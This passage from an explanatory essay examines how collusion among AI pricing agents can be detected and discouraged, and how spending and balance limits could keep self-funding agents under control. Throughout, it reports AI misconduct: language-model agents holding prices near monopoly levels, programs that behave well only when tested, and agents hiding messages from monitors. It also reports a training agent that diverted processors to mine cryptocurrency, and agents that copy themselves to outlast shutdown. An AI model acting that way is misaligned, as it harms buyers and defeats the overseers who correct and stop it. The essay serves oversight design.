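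However, Fish and colleagues found that their results survived random changes in demand and differences between the sellers. Lee also cites evidence from a real market. Assad and colleagues found that margins at German petrol stations rose after both stations in a local duopoly adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. That evidence does not come from language-model agents, though, and opening a petrol station is much harder than offering document summaries.

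Buyers also pay too much if prices are high by mistake. But these prices should be easier to correct if nobody punishes sellers for lowering them, since a seller that tries a lower price can keep the customers it wins.

Evidence from live markets between agents is missing. Keppo and colleagues used theory and simulation because companies had only recently begun using language models to set prices, so there was no large-scale public data. The x402 records show what buyers paid, but calculating Δ also requires the competitive and monopoly profits. Researchers know these in a simulation because they wrote the demand formula. In a live market, they would have to estimate how buyers respond to prices and obtain the sellers' private cost records.

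## How collusion between agents can be detected and discouraged

When several sellers' agents raise their prices on the same morning, an overseer can test for collusion without calculating the collusion index. The tests use market prices, one seller's records, the agents' written reasoning or a comparison between agents, and each test misses some kinds of collusion.

### Screening prices

In a price screen, investigators check only prices or bids, looking for patterns that competition would rarely produce, such as prices that bunch together or move at the same time. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reports that regulators routinely run such screens on wholesale electricity markets. Public bodies increasingly use machine learning to pick out suspicious bids for government contracts.

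For services that use x402, a program could each hour request quotes from every listed seller of summaries, without buying anything, and flag any group that raised its prices together.

The screen would also flag honest sellers whose model provider had raised its rates. An overseer could check the provider's price list but not the sellers' private discounts.

A screen also cannot show whether anyone enforces the high prices, and Tran and Yu point out that enforced and unenforced high prices need different remedies. If the sellers would punish a price cut, an overseer has to make punishment harder or less effective. If the agents have only misread the market, better instructions or one seller trying a lower price may be enough.

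### Auditing one seller's record

An auditor can find evidence of collusion in a seller's own records without seeing its competitors' records. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a test based on regret, which is the extra profit a seller could have made by charging different prices. A seller that keeps to a cartel's price passes up extra profit that a competitive seller would take when it can.

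Suppose an agent spends 0.4 cents on each summary and its competitors charge 0.6 cents. The agent also charges 0.6 cents, sells 1,000 summaries a day and makes a profit of $2. At 0.5 cents it would have sold 2,500 and made $2.50, so its regret is 50 cents a day. The auditor holds competitors' prices fixed at that day's levels, so a seller cannot excuse its high price by saying that a cut would have started a price war.

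The auditor repeats this for each price the agent used. If the agent charged 0.6 cents on 20 days of a month and a price it could not have improved on for the other 10, its average regret is (20 × 50 + 10 × 0) / 30, or about 33 cents a day. This measure is called calibrated regret. A looser measure compares the agent's profit with what the best single price would have earned over the whole month. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that a competitor can steer some pricing programs towards high prices without either seller failing the looser test.

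The auditor needs a log of the agent's prices, its sales, and the probability with which it chose each price. To estimate sales at 0.5 cents, for example, the auditor uses the days on which the agent charged that price. The 2024 version of the audit required the agent to have some chance of choosing every possible price. The 2025 version lets the agent avoid certain prices, but the auditor then assumes the worst case for those prices that is consistent with the data. An honest agent that always charges 0.6 cents could therefore fail the audit, because its log contains no evidence that a lower price would have earned less.

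Language-model agents usually produce one price, not a probability for each possible price. An auditor could estimate these probabilities from how often an agent charged each price over a week, for example, but this works only if the agent's pricing changes slowly.

The audit's main advantage is that a seller can pass it through its own conduct, whatever its competitors do. It also doesn't require access to the program's code. A marketplace could admit only selling agents that keep the log and pass the audit.

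Its main weakness is that the auditor may not know the seller's costs. If the agent in the example claims that a summary costs it 0.45 cents, it appears to earn a profit of $1.50 at a price of 0.6 cents and would have earned only $1.25 at 0.5 cents, so the regret disappears. The 2025 paper found the same problem with simulated sellers that had learned to charge high prices. Their regret was high when the auditor knew their costs closely, but low when the auditor accepted costs well above the real ones.

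This may be less of a problem for simple compute services, because model providers publish their rates. An auditor who knows which model writes the summaries can estimate the cost from the length of the documents. But a seller could claim that its model used thousands of hidden reasoning tokens, so the auditor would also need reliable usage records.

Failing the audit doesn't prove that a seller joined a cartel, since an agent that overcharges by mistake also has high regret.

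### Testing how a pricing program would respond

A cartel depends on how sellers would react to a price cut, but records contain only what happened. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) describes how to look for this reaction in the pricing programs themselves. The auditor stops the programs from learning and checks what price each would set after every possible combination of last period's prices.

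Two sellers with three possible prices each can produce nine combinations of prices. The auditor draws each combination as a point, with an arrow to the one the programs would choose next. In one competitive example, all nine arrows lead straight to the point where both sellers charge the low price. In a collusive example, both sellers respond to a price cut by charging the low price for a period and then returning to the high one, so almost every route passes through the same "punishment" point.

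The auditor can measure such bottlenecks without knowing costs, demand or even which points represent high prices. Eschenbaum and Meylahn tested this on 1,800 pairs of programs trained by Q-learning, the trial-and-error method used in earlier pricing experiments. The three best measures had correlations with the collusion index of between 0.57 and 0.67 in absolute value.

The method misses cartels that would respond to a price cut by charging low prices forever. Of the 28 theoretical strategy pairs it classed as competitive in the three-price market, 27 included this threat. The method would also be hard to apply to language models. Two sellers with fifteen possible prices each already have 225 price combinations, and an agent that reads twenty periods of prices and its own notes could face far too many situations to test.

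Tran and Yu's method of forcing a price cut in a copied market works on language models, but only if somebody can copy the market. Random variation can also interfere with the method. When Tran and Yu ran two identical copies without forcing a cut, models on their own servers gave matching answers in 94 to 98 per cent of calls, while models accessed through OpenAI's API matched in only 23 to 45 per cent.

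A program may also behave well only during the test. Hartline and colleagues mention Volkswagen's emissions scandal as a warning. Testers can check for this by telling the agent in some tests that nobody is monitoring it and in others that it is being evaluated, then comparing its behaviour. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend such tests in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department.

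### Reading the agents' reasoning

Language models, unlike older pricing programs, often write out their reasoning before setting a price. An overseer could search that text for plans to keep prices high, or check whether the stated reasons match the agent's behaviour.

Lee and Park tested the second idea on nine models in markets with two sellers, and on eight of those models in markets with three sellers. Each run lasted 300 rounds. The agents saw the previous round's prices and their own total profit, reasoned step by step, and set a new price.

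For markets with two sellers, Lee and Park compared the reasoning with the prices in two ways:

- Another language model listed the causes and effects that each agent mentioned, such as "my competitor's price affects my sales". Statistical tests then identified which of these relationships appeared in the data. A score of 1 means that the two lists matched perfectly.
- The researchers used key words to classify each round's reasoning as competitive, cooperative or neutral. They classified the agent's price according to whether it was below, above or close to its competitor's previous price. A gap of 0 means that stated and actual intentions had the same mix, and 1 means that they had nothing in common.

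The table shows six of the nine models.

| Model | Collusion index | Match between stated and actual causes | Gap between stated and actual intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

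Misleading reasoning was not a sign of collusion. GPT-5 described the causes of its behaviour most accurately and still earned more than the competitive profit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 colluded the most, but its stated intentions closely matched its prices. The models whose stated intentions differed most from their prices earned less than the competitive profit.

The agents had instructions to maximise long-run profit, so their reasoning can be both honest and collusive. An agent can correctly reason that undercutting would lead to a price war, decide to keep its price high, and then do so, and an overseer looking for lies would find none.

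The measures are rough. In one market with three Sonnet agents, each mentioned both competitors, but the tests found only one of the six possible influences between sellers. This may be partly because statistical tests detect little when prices hardly move, and in a typical run Sonnet's prices settled near the monopoly level within 20 rounds.

Lee and Park conclude that monitoring an agent's reasoning cannot be the only safeguard. Their results are more encouraging for the first idea, reading the text for cooperative plans, although they did not test it as a detector. Sonnet's stated intentions were close to its actual ones, so an overseer who read its reasoning could have recognised the coordination.

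Looking for collusion by reading what agents write would also raise false alarms. In Tran and Yu's experiments, GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its responses, though it rarely reached cartel-like prices. Other models mentioned them in up to 16 per cent of responses and never retaliated. When agents in a simulated trading market could send messages, 79 to 84 per cent of the messages proposed acting together, yet no agent punished another for not cooperating.

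A developer could make matters worse by training agents to avoid suspicious statements. Reid and colleagues warn that this gives agents a reason to coordinate in less visible ways. Agents may also be able to hide messages in ordinary-looking text, and a monitor that reads only the words could miss them.

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) uses simple classifiers, known as probes, to look for signs of collusion in the numbers a model computes as it works. Probes require access to the model's internals, which for a proprietary model usually only the developer has.

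Probes may also react to something that merely accompanies collusion. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) therefore tests monitors on honest groups that resemble colluding ones. In some, the agents coordinate honestly in private, and in others, they are told to collude but refuse. A probe that flags the groups that refuse may be detecting the instruction rather than the agents' response to it.

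### Why one agent's record may not be enough

Some coordination cannot be detected from any single agent's record. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* using an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid.

Two agents each bid an amount between $0 and $1, with every amount equally likely, and the seller takes the higher bid. If the agents bid independently, the seller receives about 67 cents on average. If their bids are always identical, the seller receives only 50 cents, a quarter less. Each agent's own bids follow the same pattern in both cases, averaging 50 cents and spread evenly between $0 and $1.

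If two agents coordinate but each one's bids look honest on their own, a test that examines one agent at a time cannot distinguish them from honest bidders. If it wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest bidders, it will also flag 5 per cent of coordinating ones, however many bids it examines. Comparing the two agents' bids would quickly expose the pattern.

A research agent that buys a summary from the cheaper of two sellers pays more on average if the sellers' quotes move together. If each quote is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6 cents, the agent pays an average of about 0.47 cents when the quotes are independent and 0.5 cents when they are always identical.

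Price screens can still be useful despite this result, because the high prices were visible in the experiments where agents kept prices above the competitive level. Xu and colleagues describe a different harm, in which each seller's prices look normal but the buyer loses the benefit of comparing them.

Audits that measure regret, the amount a bidder could gain by changing its strategy, may miss this harm too. Honest bids vary for reasons an auditor can't explain, so honest bidders already have some regret. Xu and colleagues calculated that a bidder's regret was 0.0193 per round when bids were independent, but only 0.0047 when they were nearly identical. An audit lenient enough to pass the honest bidders would therefore also pass the coordinating ones. This conclusion depends on how much honest bids vary, and Xu and colleagues have proved only part of the argument.

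### How similar agents on the same model are

Agents can act alike without planning to, because two copies of a model may react the same way to the same information. Xu and colleagues tested this with twenty models from nineteen developers. They gave each model three sets of instructions, making sixty agents, and had the agents bid on made-up orders for 200 rounds at each of five settings.

Agents' bids can be similar without collusion, since all the agents might bid more for a large order. The researchers therefore removed the part of each bid that six visible features of the order could explain, and measured the correlation between what was left. A correlation of 1 would mean that the remaining parts moved together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

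At one setting, agents on the same model had an average correlation of +0.053 (likely range 0.030 to 0.078), compared with +0.0001 for agents on different models. The figure for individual developers varied widely, from −0.05 to +0.17.

This effect is weak. If two bids follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.053 reduces what the seller gains from having a second bidder by less than 3 per cent. The effect could matter more in a market where many agents run on one model, but the experiment doesn't measure that loss.

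The similarity also depended on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. The average correlation fell from 0.070 at the lowest temperature to about zero at the highest. A marketplace could therefore require agents to run at a higher temperature, though this would also make their bids more erratic.

### When honest competitors look alike

Comparing agents can reveal collusion only if honest competitors look different from colluding ones. To find out how similar real competitors are, Xu and colleagues studied 77,684 bids made by 39 bidders over 24 days in an auction on the Ethereum blockchain. In this auction, companies bid for the right to assemble the next block of transactions. The bidders use specialised software, not language models.

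Many pairs of agents were closely correlated. After the researchers removed pairs known to have the same operator, the most similar 5 per cent of the remaining pairs had correlations above 0.81. Removing more pairs that seemed to share infrastructure lowered that threshold to 0.50. An overseer who wants to accuse no more than 5 per cent of honest pairs would therefore have to ignore any correlation below 0.50, which is about ten times the average for agents on the same model.

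More data would not solve the problem. Xu and colleagues varied how many rounds they examined for 55 pairs with long records. With thirty times as much data, the correlation that could arise by chance fell from 0.153 to 0.028, but the threshold for honest pairs stayed at around 0.9. (This threshold is higher because in some of these pairs both agents had the same operator.) The similarity was real, so a longer record only measured it more precisely.

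Xu and colleagues estimate that five coordinating bidders with correlations of 0.50 could take 4.6 per cent of the sellers' revenue. The estimate applies only to the auction they studied, and they did not measure how similar honest sellers of AI services are. They also cannot confirm that every pair they treated as honest was honest. If some were colluding, the true threshold would be lower.

### Counting independent decision-makers

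The five pairs of bidding identities that looked most suspicious had correlations as high as 0.992, but each pair belonged to one operator, which is lawful in that market. Xu and colleagues therefore suggest that overseers count the independent decision-makers in a market instead of trying to tell conspiracy from shared ownership.

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of all sellers' market shares. It is close to 0 when there are many small sellers and equals 1 for a monopoly.

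Suppose ten wallets each sell 10 per cent of all document summaries. The index is 10 × 0.1² = 0.10. If an overseer discovers that one operator runs four of the wallets, the four count as one seller with a 40 per cent share, and the index rises to 0.4² + 6 × 0.1² = 0.22. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized sellers that would produce the same index. In this example, that number falls from 10 to about 4.5.

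In the Ethereum auction, counting the 40 bidding identities separately gave a concentration index of 0.0655, equivalent to about 15 equal bidders. Grouping them into 23 operators raised the index to 0.2277, equivalent to fewer than 5. When Xu and colleagues also grouped identities that behaved alike, the index reached 0.2782.

These figures cover a single day, and the shares measure how often each bidder had the highest bid, not how much it sold. The public labels that identify operators cover only bidders that have won at least one block. Grouping bidders by behaviour alone was unreliable, because the increase in the index ranged from 42 to 143 per cent depending on the researchers' choices.

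For sellers paid through x402, an overseer could group wallets by tracing who funded them and where their money went. Operators can hide these links, so the resulting index would be a minimum. A high index would identify markets where buyers have fewer real choices than the list of sellers suggests, though it would not prove collusion.

Calculating the index by model as well as by operator would give a better picture than either figure alone. Three independent companies whose agents all run on the same model count as three operators, yet their agents may open with the same price. Grouping the companies as one seller would go too far, because the correlation in Xu and colleagues' experiment was weak.

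### Penalties and rewards

Idowu and colleagues sort the tools used against cartels into five groups and consider how each might apply to AI agents. Sanctions punish colluders, leniency rewards those who confess, monitoring detects collusion, market design makes it harder, and governance sets rules for the system's builders and supervisors.

Some of these tools work only if there is somebody to punish.

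| Tool | Does it need a punishable party? | Main difficulty with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fines and lost deposits | Yes | The operator may abandon the wallet |
| Suspension from a market | Yes | The agent can return under a new identity |
| Immunity for the first to confess | Yes | False reports, and agents with nothing to confess |
| Guaranteed income for the first to cut its price | No, but someone must fund it | Sellers may collude in order to collect it |
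| Private quotes and delayed price data | No | Buyers also lose information |
| Easy entry for new sellers | No | Little help where only one company supplies a model |

A fine deters collusion if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. If collusion earns an agent's operator an extra $2 a day, or $60 a month, and the chance of getting caught in that month is one in ten, the fine must be more than $600. But an operator with $20 in its wallet could abandon the wallet and open another instead of paying.

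If a marketplace required a $600 deposit from sellers, it would keep out the newcomers who might undercut the cartel, because a new seller would have to sell 150,000 summaries at 0.4 cents each to take in that much.

A marketplace that suspends an agent has to decide what counts as the same agent. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer could change a suspended model slightly and release it under a new name. A ban on the operator would be harder to escape, provided the marketplace knows who the operator is.

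Penalties can discourage collusion in a simulated market that agents cannot leave. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated markets in which two agents repeatedly decided how much of several goods to produce. They ran each of three conditions 90 times. In the first, the agents had no special rules. In the second, their instructions included a written ban on collusion. In the third, one program checked the market's results for evidence of coordination, and another applied penalties from a published list.

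Severe collusion occurred in half of the runs without rules (about 45) and in 5.6 per cent of the runs with penalties (about 5). The written ban produced no reliable improvement, so merely telling an agent not to collude is unlikely to help much.

The result may overstate how well the system works, because the researchers judged collusion by how the agents divided the market, and the enforcement program also relied on market results. Agents that learned to avoid the program's triggers could have scored well without competing any harder.

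Leniency gives cartel members a reason to report one another. When the European Commission fined truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, MAN avoided its entire fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. A marketplace could offer similar immunity to the first operator that hands over its agent's logs. But operators could file false reports about competitors, and if their agents arrived at high prices without any agreement, operators may have no evidence to offer.

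Idowu and colleagues also describe a reward that requires no confession. The marketplace promises to top up the income of the first seller to cut its price if the others retaliate by cutting theirs. Since retaliation would no longer hurt that seller, each seller has a reason to cut first. In theory, prices fall at once and the marketplace never has to pay, but sellers might take turns colluding and collecting the money.

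### Who can apply these tools

An operator profits when its agents collude, so it has little reason to look for evidence of collusion. Reid and colleagues therefore classify settings by who can make the operator look for it.

Within one company, managers control every agent and can inspect all of the agents' messages. A trading agreement between several companies can require each one to monitor its agents and share the results. Their marketplace can also automatically suspend sellers whose prices rise together. In an open network, no central authority can impose these measures.

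Reid and colleagues illustrate the second setting with an imaginary online marketplace where sellers' agents learn that undercutting one another isn't profitable. If monitoring an agent's reasoning reveals this, its company must tell the marketplace and withdraw the agent. If monitoring misses it, the marketplace can still detect the matching price rises.

Automatic suspension would be risky in a market for AI services, because a change in one provider's rates could raise many sellers' prices on the same day without any collusion. A marketplace could first check whether costs had changed, or refer the case to a person. Idowu and colleagues recommend that people be able to freeze a market, and that whoever tunes an agent for profit have no say over the thresholds for detecting collusion. They also suggest testing agents in simulations and small pilots before letting them trade freely.

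Most x402 sales between strangers seem to belong to the third setting. A seller there needs only a server and a wallet, so an overseer may not be able to identify the operator in order to fine them.

### Making collusion harder without punishing anyone

An overseer can discourage collusion by changing how a market works, without having to identify or accuse anyone. For example, buyers could ask for private quotes, so that a seller can undercut its competitors without their noticing. In the pricing experiment by Keppo and colleagues, unequal access to price data brought prices much closer to the competitive level, which supports this idea. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) likewise finds that, when sellers change their prices at different times, collusion depends strongly on what information their programs use.

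Sellers using x402 can request each other's quotes. A server could keep its prices private by quoting only to known buyers, but then strangers could no longer buy without an account. A marketplace could instead hide individual prices and publish delayed averages, but buyers would find it harder to compare sellers, and researchers would lose the data they need for price screens.

A narrower restriction covers only announcements that help sellers but not buyers. In 2016, the European Commission got container shipping companies to stop publishing price increases they had not committed to. A marketplace for agents could similarly show only prices at which a buyer can purchase immediately.

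New sellers can also break up a cartel. Idowu and colleagues cite the French mobile phone market, where three companies had avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth, Free Mobile, entered in 2012. The three then launched low-cost brands of their own. A marketplace for document summaries should therefore avoid large deposits or slow approval that would discourage new sellers.

Idowu and colleagues also recommend a mix of models. The evidence for this is weaker, since mixing vendors did not reliably lower the collusion index in Lee's experiment with four sellers. It may still make quotes more independent, because Xu and colleagues found almost no correlation between different models after accounting for the visible features of each order. More independent quotes could help a buyer who compares them, even if the average price stayed the same.

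## Limits on what agents may hold, spend and convert

An agent that sells its work above cost earns a surplus, which it can spend on its own computing. Suppose the market analyst stops paying for the research agent, but nobody shuts the research agent down. It uses the wallet it still has to rent a server for $1 a day, and sells document summaries that each cost it 0.4 cents in model use. At a price of 0.5 cents, 1,000 sales a day cover the server and the agent can keep running. At 0.6 cents, it needs only 500. If competition pushes the price down to 0.4 cents, the agent makes no profit on each summary and can't cover the server however many it sells.

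Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give the general condition for an agent to fund itself:

E(R) ≥ C(models) + C(tools) + C(servers) + C(fees) + C(retries)

E(R) is the revenue the agent expects over some period. The costs are model calls, outside tools, servers, payment fees and failed attempts.

The company that hosts an agent meeting this condition can still turn off its server, however much money the agent's wallet holds. Stopping the agent becomes difficult once it can rent new servers and copy itself to them faster than hosting companies shut the copies down. Each copy costs money, so a limit on money could also slow the copying.

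Qu and colleagues expect that developers will at first want a share of what such agents earn. All the copies of an agent might use one wallet that the developer can also draw on, or each copy might pass on part of its surplus to the developer. With a shared wallet, the developer can stop the copies by emptying it.

### How close agents are to paying their own way

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the British government published in December 2025, includes results from RepliBench. RepliBench tests skills that an AI model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as buying computing from a cloud company and passing the identity checks that financial services require. On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. Models did best at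 obtaining money and computing, and worse at installing copies on new machines and keeping access to them.

The tests are simplified versions of real tasks, and a real attempt would have to combine many of these tasks undetected. The AI Security Institute had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves unprompted. But models have improved a lot since summer 2025, so current ones would probably score higher.

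Some developers are deliberately building agents that fund themselves. Sigil, the creator of Conway's Automaton, describes it as an agent that pays for its own computer, improves itself and makes copies of itself. The project's definition of an automaton ends, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." This is a design goal and doesn't show that any automaton has covered its costs. Sigil buys the physical servers for Conway Cloud, the project's hosting service, so a person could still switch off the automatons that run there.

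Software does not need AI to pay its own rent. Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, describe a fleet of rented servers that share freely licensed videos. Every twelve hours, the program on each server applies fixed rules:

1. If it has paid for less than two more days, it sends its Bitcoin to the richest server in the fleet and lets its own lease run out.
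2. If it has paid for less than 30 more days, it buys more time.
3. If it could pay for a new server and still afford 81 to 114 days for itself, it rents one and gives it 40 per cent of its remaining Bitcoin. The exact number of days depends on a "caution" setting, which each new server inherits with a small random change.

Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the program on replicas of the Bitcoin payment network and a server marketplace. The fleet grew to 33 servers on a starting sum of €10,000, which ran out on day 153. With simulated income, the fleet stayed between 40 and 80 servers over 510 days, during which 268 servers started and 190 expired. Servers with less cautious settings copied themselves sooner, and those settings spread.

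The experiment assumes that money comes in, so it shows that the rules work in that case, but not whether users would pay. The fleet also has a weak point, because every server checks one code repository each minute and installs any update. Whoever controls that repository could stop all the servers at once.

There is little evidence of real earnings by AI agents. Qu and colleagues cite a developer who reported that an agent had written more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model that costs roughly $1 an hour to run, or $168 for a full week. An agent that earned $200 and ran on that model all week would have about $32 left for everything else. But the $200 comes from one person's account of one week, which doesn't cover what the agent spent.

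An agent can also take computing power without paying for it. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes an incident during the training of ROME, a model that learned software tasks by practising them. A firewall reported suspicious traffic from the training servers, and the researchers first suspected an ordinary security problem. When they compared the alerts with the training records, they found that the agent had caused the traffic. Without being instructed to, it had diverted processors from its training to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a connection to an outside machine.

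The account gives no figure for the coins mined and does not describe the agent spending any. It is evidence that training can lead an agent to misuse computing resources, which is different from an agent funding itself. A spending cap would not have helped, because the agent did not have to buy anything.

### How countries limit the movement of money

Governments have long dealt with a similar problem by using capital controls, which limit the movement of value into or out of an economy. Limits on outflow protect a country's exchange rate and its foreign currency reserves when many investors try to leave at once. In September 1998, for example, Malaysia barred foreign investors from taking out the proceeds of share sales for a year, though it replaced the ban with a tax within months.

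Limits on inflow are meant to prevent the boom that often comes before such a rush. In the 1990s, Chile made many foreign lenders leave part of their money with the central bank, without interest, for up to a year. This made short loans much more expensive but added little to the yearly cost of long ones.

People find ways around these limits. China lets each resident buy up to $50,000 worth of foreign currency a year, and some who want to move more have used the quotas of friends and relatives.

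Trade offers companies a larger loophole, because a country that restricts investment abroad still has to let importers pay for goods. An importer can buy machines worth $600,000 from a foreign partner who sends an invoice for $1 million. The authorities approve the payment, and the partner puts the extra $400,000 into the importer's account abroad. An exporter can get the same result by invoicing goods for less than they are worth and collecting the rest abroad. Customs officers can compare invoices with normal prices and open containers to count the goods, but a service has no shipment for them to inspect.

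### Where the border of an agents' economy runs

Tomašev and colleagues treat permeability between the agents' economy and the human one as the main thing a designer should try to control. They expect the right level to differ by sector. For example, agents might have to prove themselves in a sealed market before doing risky work but not before doing low-risk work. Capital controls are one way to set the level of permeability.

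Money enters the agents' economy when an operator funds a wallet, and leaves when an operator cashes out an agent's earnings. Agents also affect the human economy when they buy things such as advertisements or people's work. Qu and colleagues mention a platform where agents can already hire people for physical tasks. If the sellers accept the agents' currency, a limit on converting it into dollars will not stop these purchases.

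A compute credit that buys only computing would stop agents from buying anything else with it, as long as nobody offered dollars for it. But an agent needs computing to keep running, so it could still use the credits to fund itself. An overseer worried about abandoned agents therefore has to control the purchase of computing. Hosting companies could check who is renting a server and whether that person still wants it, much as export rules on computing already make some sellers check their buyers.

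### What each control would do

A spending cap limits how much an agent can do in a day, while a balance cap limits how long it can run without income. If the abandoned research agent's server costs $1 a day and its wallet may hold at most $5, the agent stops within about five days of losing its customers. The cap does not stop it while customers keep paying. Either the wallet software or the currency's issuer could enforce the cap and send any surplus to the principal. An honest agent with an unusually large bill would have to pause its work and ask for more.

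The issuer of a credit can also make it expire. This would be especially useful against abandoned agents if only the principal could renew the credits, because an agent would run out once its principal stopped renewing them. But the agent could avoid this by earning stablecoins instead. Expiry also encourages waste, since an agent has little reason not to spend expiring credits on something like a summary nobody needs. If the issuer bans transfers altogether, agents cannot pay each other in credits, and their trade will probably continue in dollars.

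An exchange could delay conversion into dollars or require a person to approve it. If the translation agent's operator sells $1,000 of work a day and has to wait three days to convert the income, it always has $3,000 tied up, although its own suppliers may want their money at once. ClawCoin's limits on redemptions would cause similar delays. A delay is useful only if someone examines the payment in the meantime. Wang warns of "approval fatigue", in which an attacker triggers so many requests that the reviewer stops reading them. In Wang's example, 50 requests arrive in 30 minutes, which leaves the reviewer 36 seconds for each.

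A tax on transfers makes it expensive to send the same money round in circles. A 1 per cent tax on the $23.9 million of payments that Ling and colleagues classified as fictitious would have cost the operators $239,000. But the tax also falls on honest chains of suppliers, so it favours large companies that do everything themselves. In the earlier example, the analyst's $1.00 translation involved $2.20 of payments, so the tax would be 2.2 cents. If the first supplier did the translation itself and bought the model calls directly, the payments would total $1.50 and the tax 1.5 cents.

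*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes a tax that rises with an agent's market power. Agents that break the rules would lose their deposits and have their payments suspended. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, and the design relies on the NetX coin, so the foundation could gain if people adopted the design. A rising tax gives an operator a reason to split one large agent into many small ones.

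Automatic halts act faster than any reviewer. On US stock exchanges, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 index normally stops trading for 15 minutes. A marketplace for agents could stop payments when prices or volumes jump. This would leave some agents unable to pay for a fact-check of a translation they had already bought. Agents that expect a halt may also rush to trade before it begins, which makes the jump worse.

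The issuer of a stablecoin can stop a single agent from using it. Circle, for example, can block an address from sending or receiving USDC, the stablecoin used in nearly all x402 payments. Qu and colleagues point out that nobody can disable a cryptographic wallet on the blockchain itself, but Circle can still block the USDC inside it. They want authorities to be able to freeze or seize an agent's funds, because this would still work after the people behind the agent had lost interest or disappeared. Circle could not block an agent's funds if the agent held Bitcoin instead.

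| Control | Who could enforce it | Cost to honest users | A way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on balance or spending | Wallet software or the currency's issuer | Interrupted jobs | Open more wallets |
| Expiring credits | The issuer | Wasteful spending before the deadline | Earn another currency |
| Credits that nobody can transfer | The issuer | No payments between agents in credits | Use the credits to do work for others and charge dollars |
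| Approval or delay at conversion | An exchange or the issuer | Reviewers' time and tied-up money | Convert small sums that attract no review |
| Tax on transfers | A marketplace, a facilitator or a government | Higher prices, especially in long chains | Settle only the net amount |
| Automatic halt | A marketplace or a stablecoin issuer | Half-finished jobs | Move to another market or coin |

### Limits that a person sets

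Wang's AESP, the protocol that gives an agent a new address for every transaction, also includes a detailed system of spending limits. Separate software holds the keys, and the agent can only ask it to sign. That software reads the recipient and the amount from the transaction itself, so a hijacked agent cannot describe one payment and obtain a signature for another. It then checks:

1. whether the amount is within the limit for a single payment;
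2. whether the time is within permitted hours;
3. whether the recipient is on the approved list;
4. whether the blockchain is on the approved list;
5. whether the type of transaction is on the approved list;
6. whether this is a first payment that a person has to review;
7. whether the wallet would keep its minimum balance;
8. whether the payment fits the daily, weekly and monthly budgets.

The software signs automatically if the payment passes every check the owner has switched on. Otherwise, it sends the request to the owner's device. The owner has to confirm any budget increase with a fingerprint or face scan.

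The software checks the budget and reserves the money in a single step, so two simultaneous requests cannot both use the last $10. A sub-agent's spending also counts against its parent's budget. If the research agent has a budget of $100 a day and ten sub-agents, the eleven agents together can spend no more than $100 a day.

Owners can still allow more than they intend. AESP treats the same stablecoin on two blockchains as two separate assets, so a limit of $100 on each allows $200 in total. If an agent has several policies, it can make any payment that at least one of them permits. A budget also does not spread spending over the day, so an attacker who controls the agent could spend all of it within seconds of the start of the permitted hours.

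The owner can freeze an agent at any time, but a freeze does not recall payments already sent. All these protections fail if the agent can access the signing keys without going through the checks, or if someone takes over the owner's device.

Wang's software tests check the code but do not show how well the limits would work against real attackers. Wang sets a target of automatically blocking at least 90 per cent of unauthorised payments while blocking or escalating no more than 5 per cent of legitimate ones. Even if that target were met, an agent that makes 1,000 legitimate purchases a day could have 50 of them blocked or escalated.

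### Budgets that depend on test results

An owner may not know how much to trust an agent. In *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, Baxi (2026) proposes setting each agent's budget based on its performance in three tests. The first checks whether the agent follows its constraints when its instructions are shortened, the second whether it accepts invented facts, and the third how it behaves in ethical dilemmas under pressure.

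An agent's lowest result determines its tier. Agents in the bottom tier may carry out small tasks that someone has already approved. Higher tiers let them accept contracts with verifiable goals, then choose their own trading partners, then create sub-agents, and finally modify themselves. The budget rises with each tier.

Baxi does not specify the thresholds, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose every test requires a score of 0.3 for tier 1, 0.5 for tier 2 and 0.7 for tier 3, and the tiers have budgets of $10, $100 and $1,000. An agent that scores 0.90, 0.80 and 0.55 is in tier 2, with a budget of $100, because its lowest score determines its tier.

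Certified scores also shrink over time by a factor of e^(−λt), where t is the time since the test and λ is the decay rate. If λ is 0.01 per day, the score of 0.55 falls below 0.5 after ten days. The agent then drops to tier 1 unless it passes the tests again. It also faces random audits, and any change to its model cancels its certificate.

When one agent hires another, the supplier must have its own certificate for the task, and the hiring agent is liable for any violation. A chain of agents may take on only the tasks its weakest agent is permitted to do, so a highly rated agent cannot lend its permissions to an unqualified supplier.

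The budget in Baxi's main proof limits the total penalties an agent would owe if it broke all its current contracts. It does not limit savings, so an agent could still accumulate enough money to run for years.

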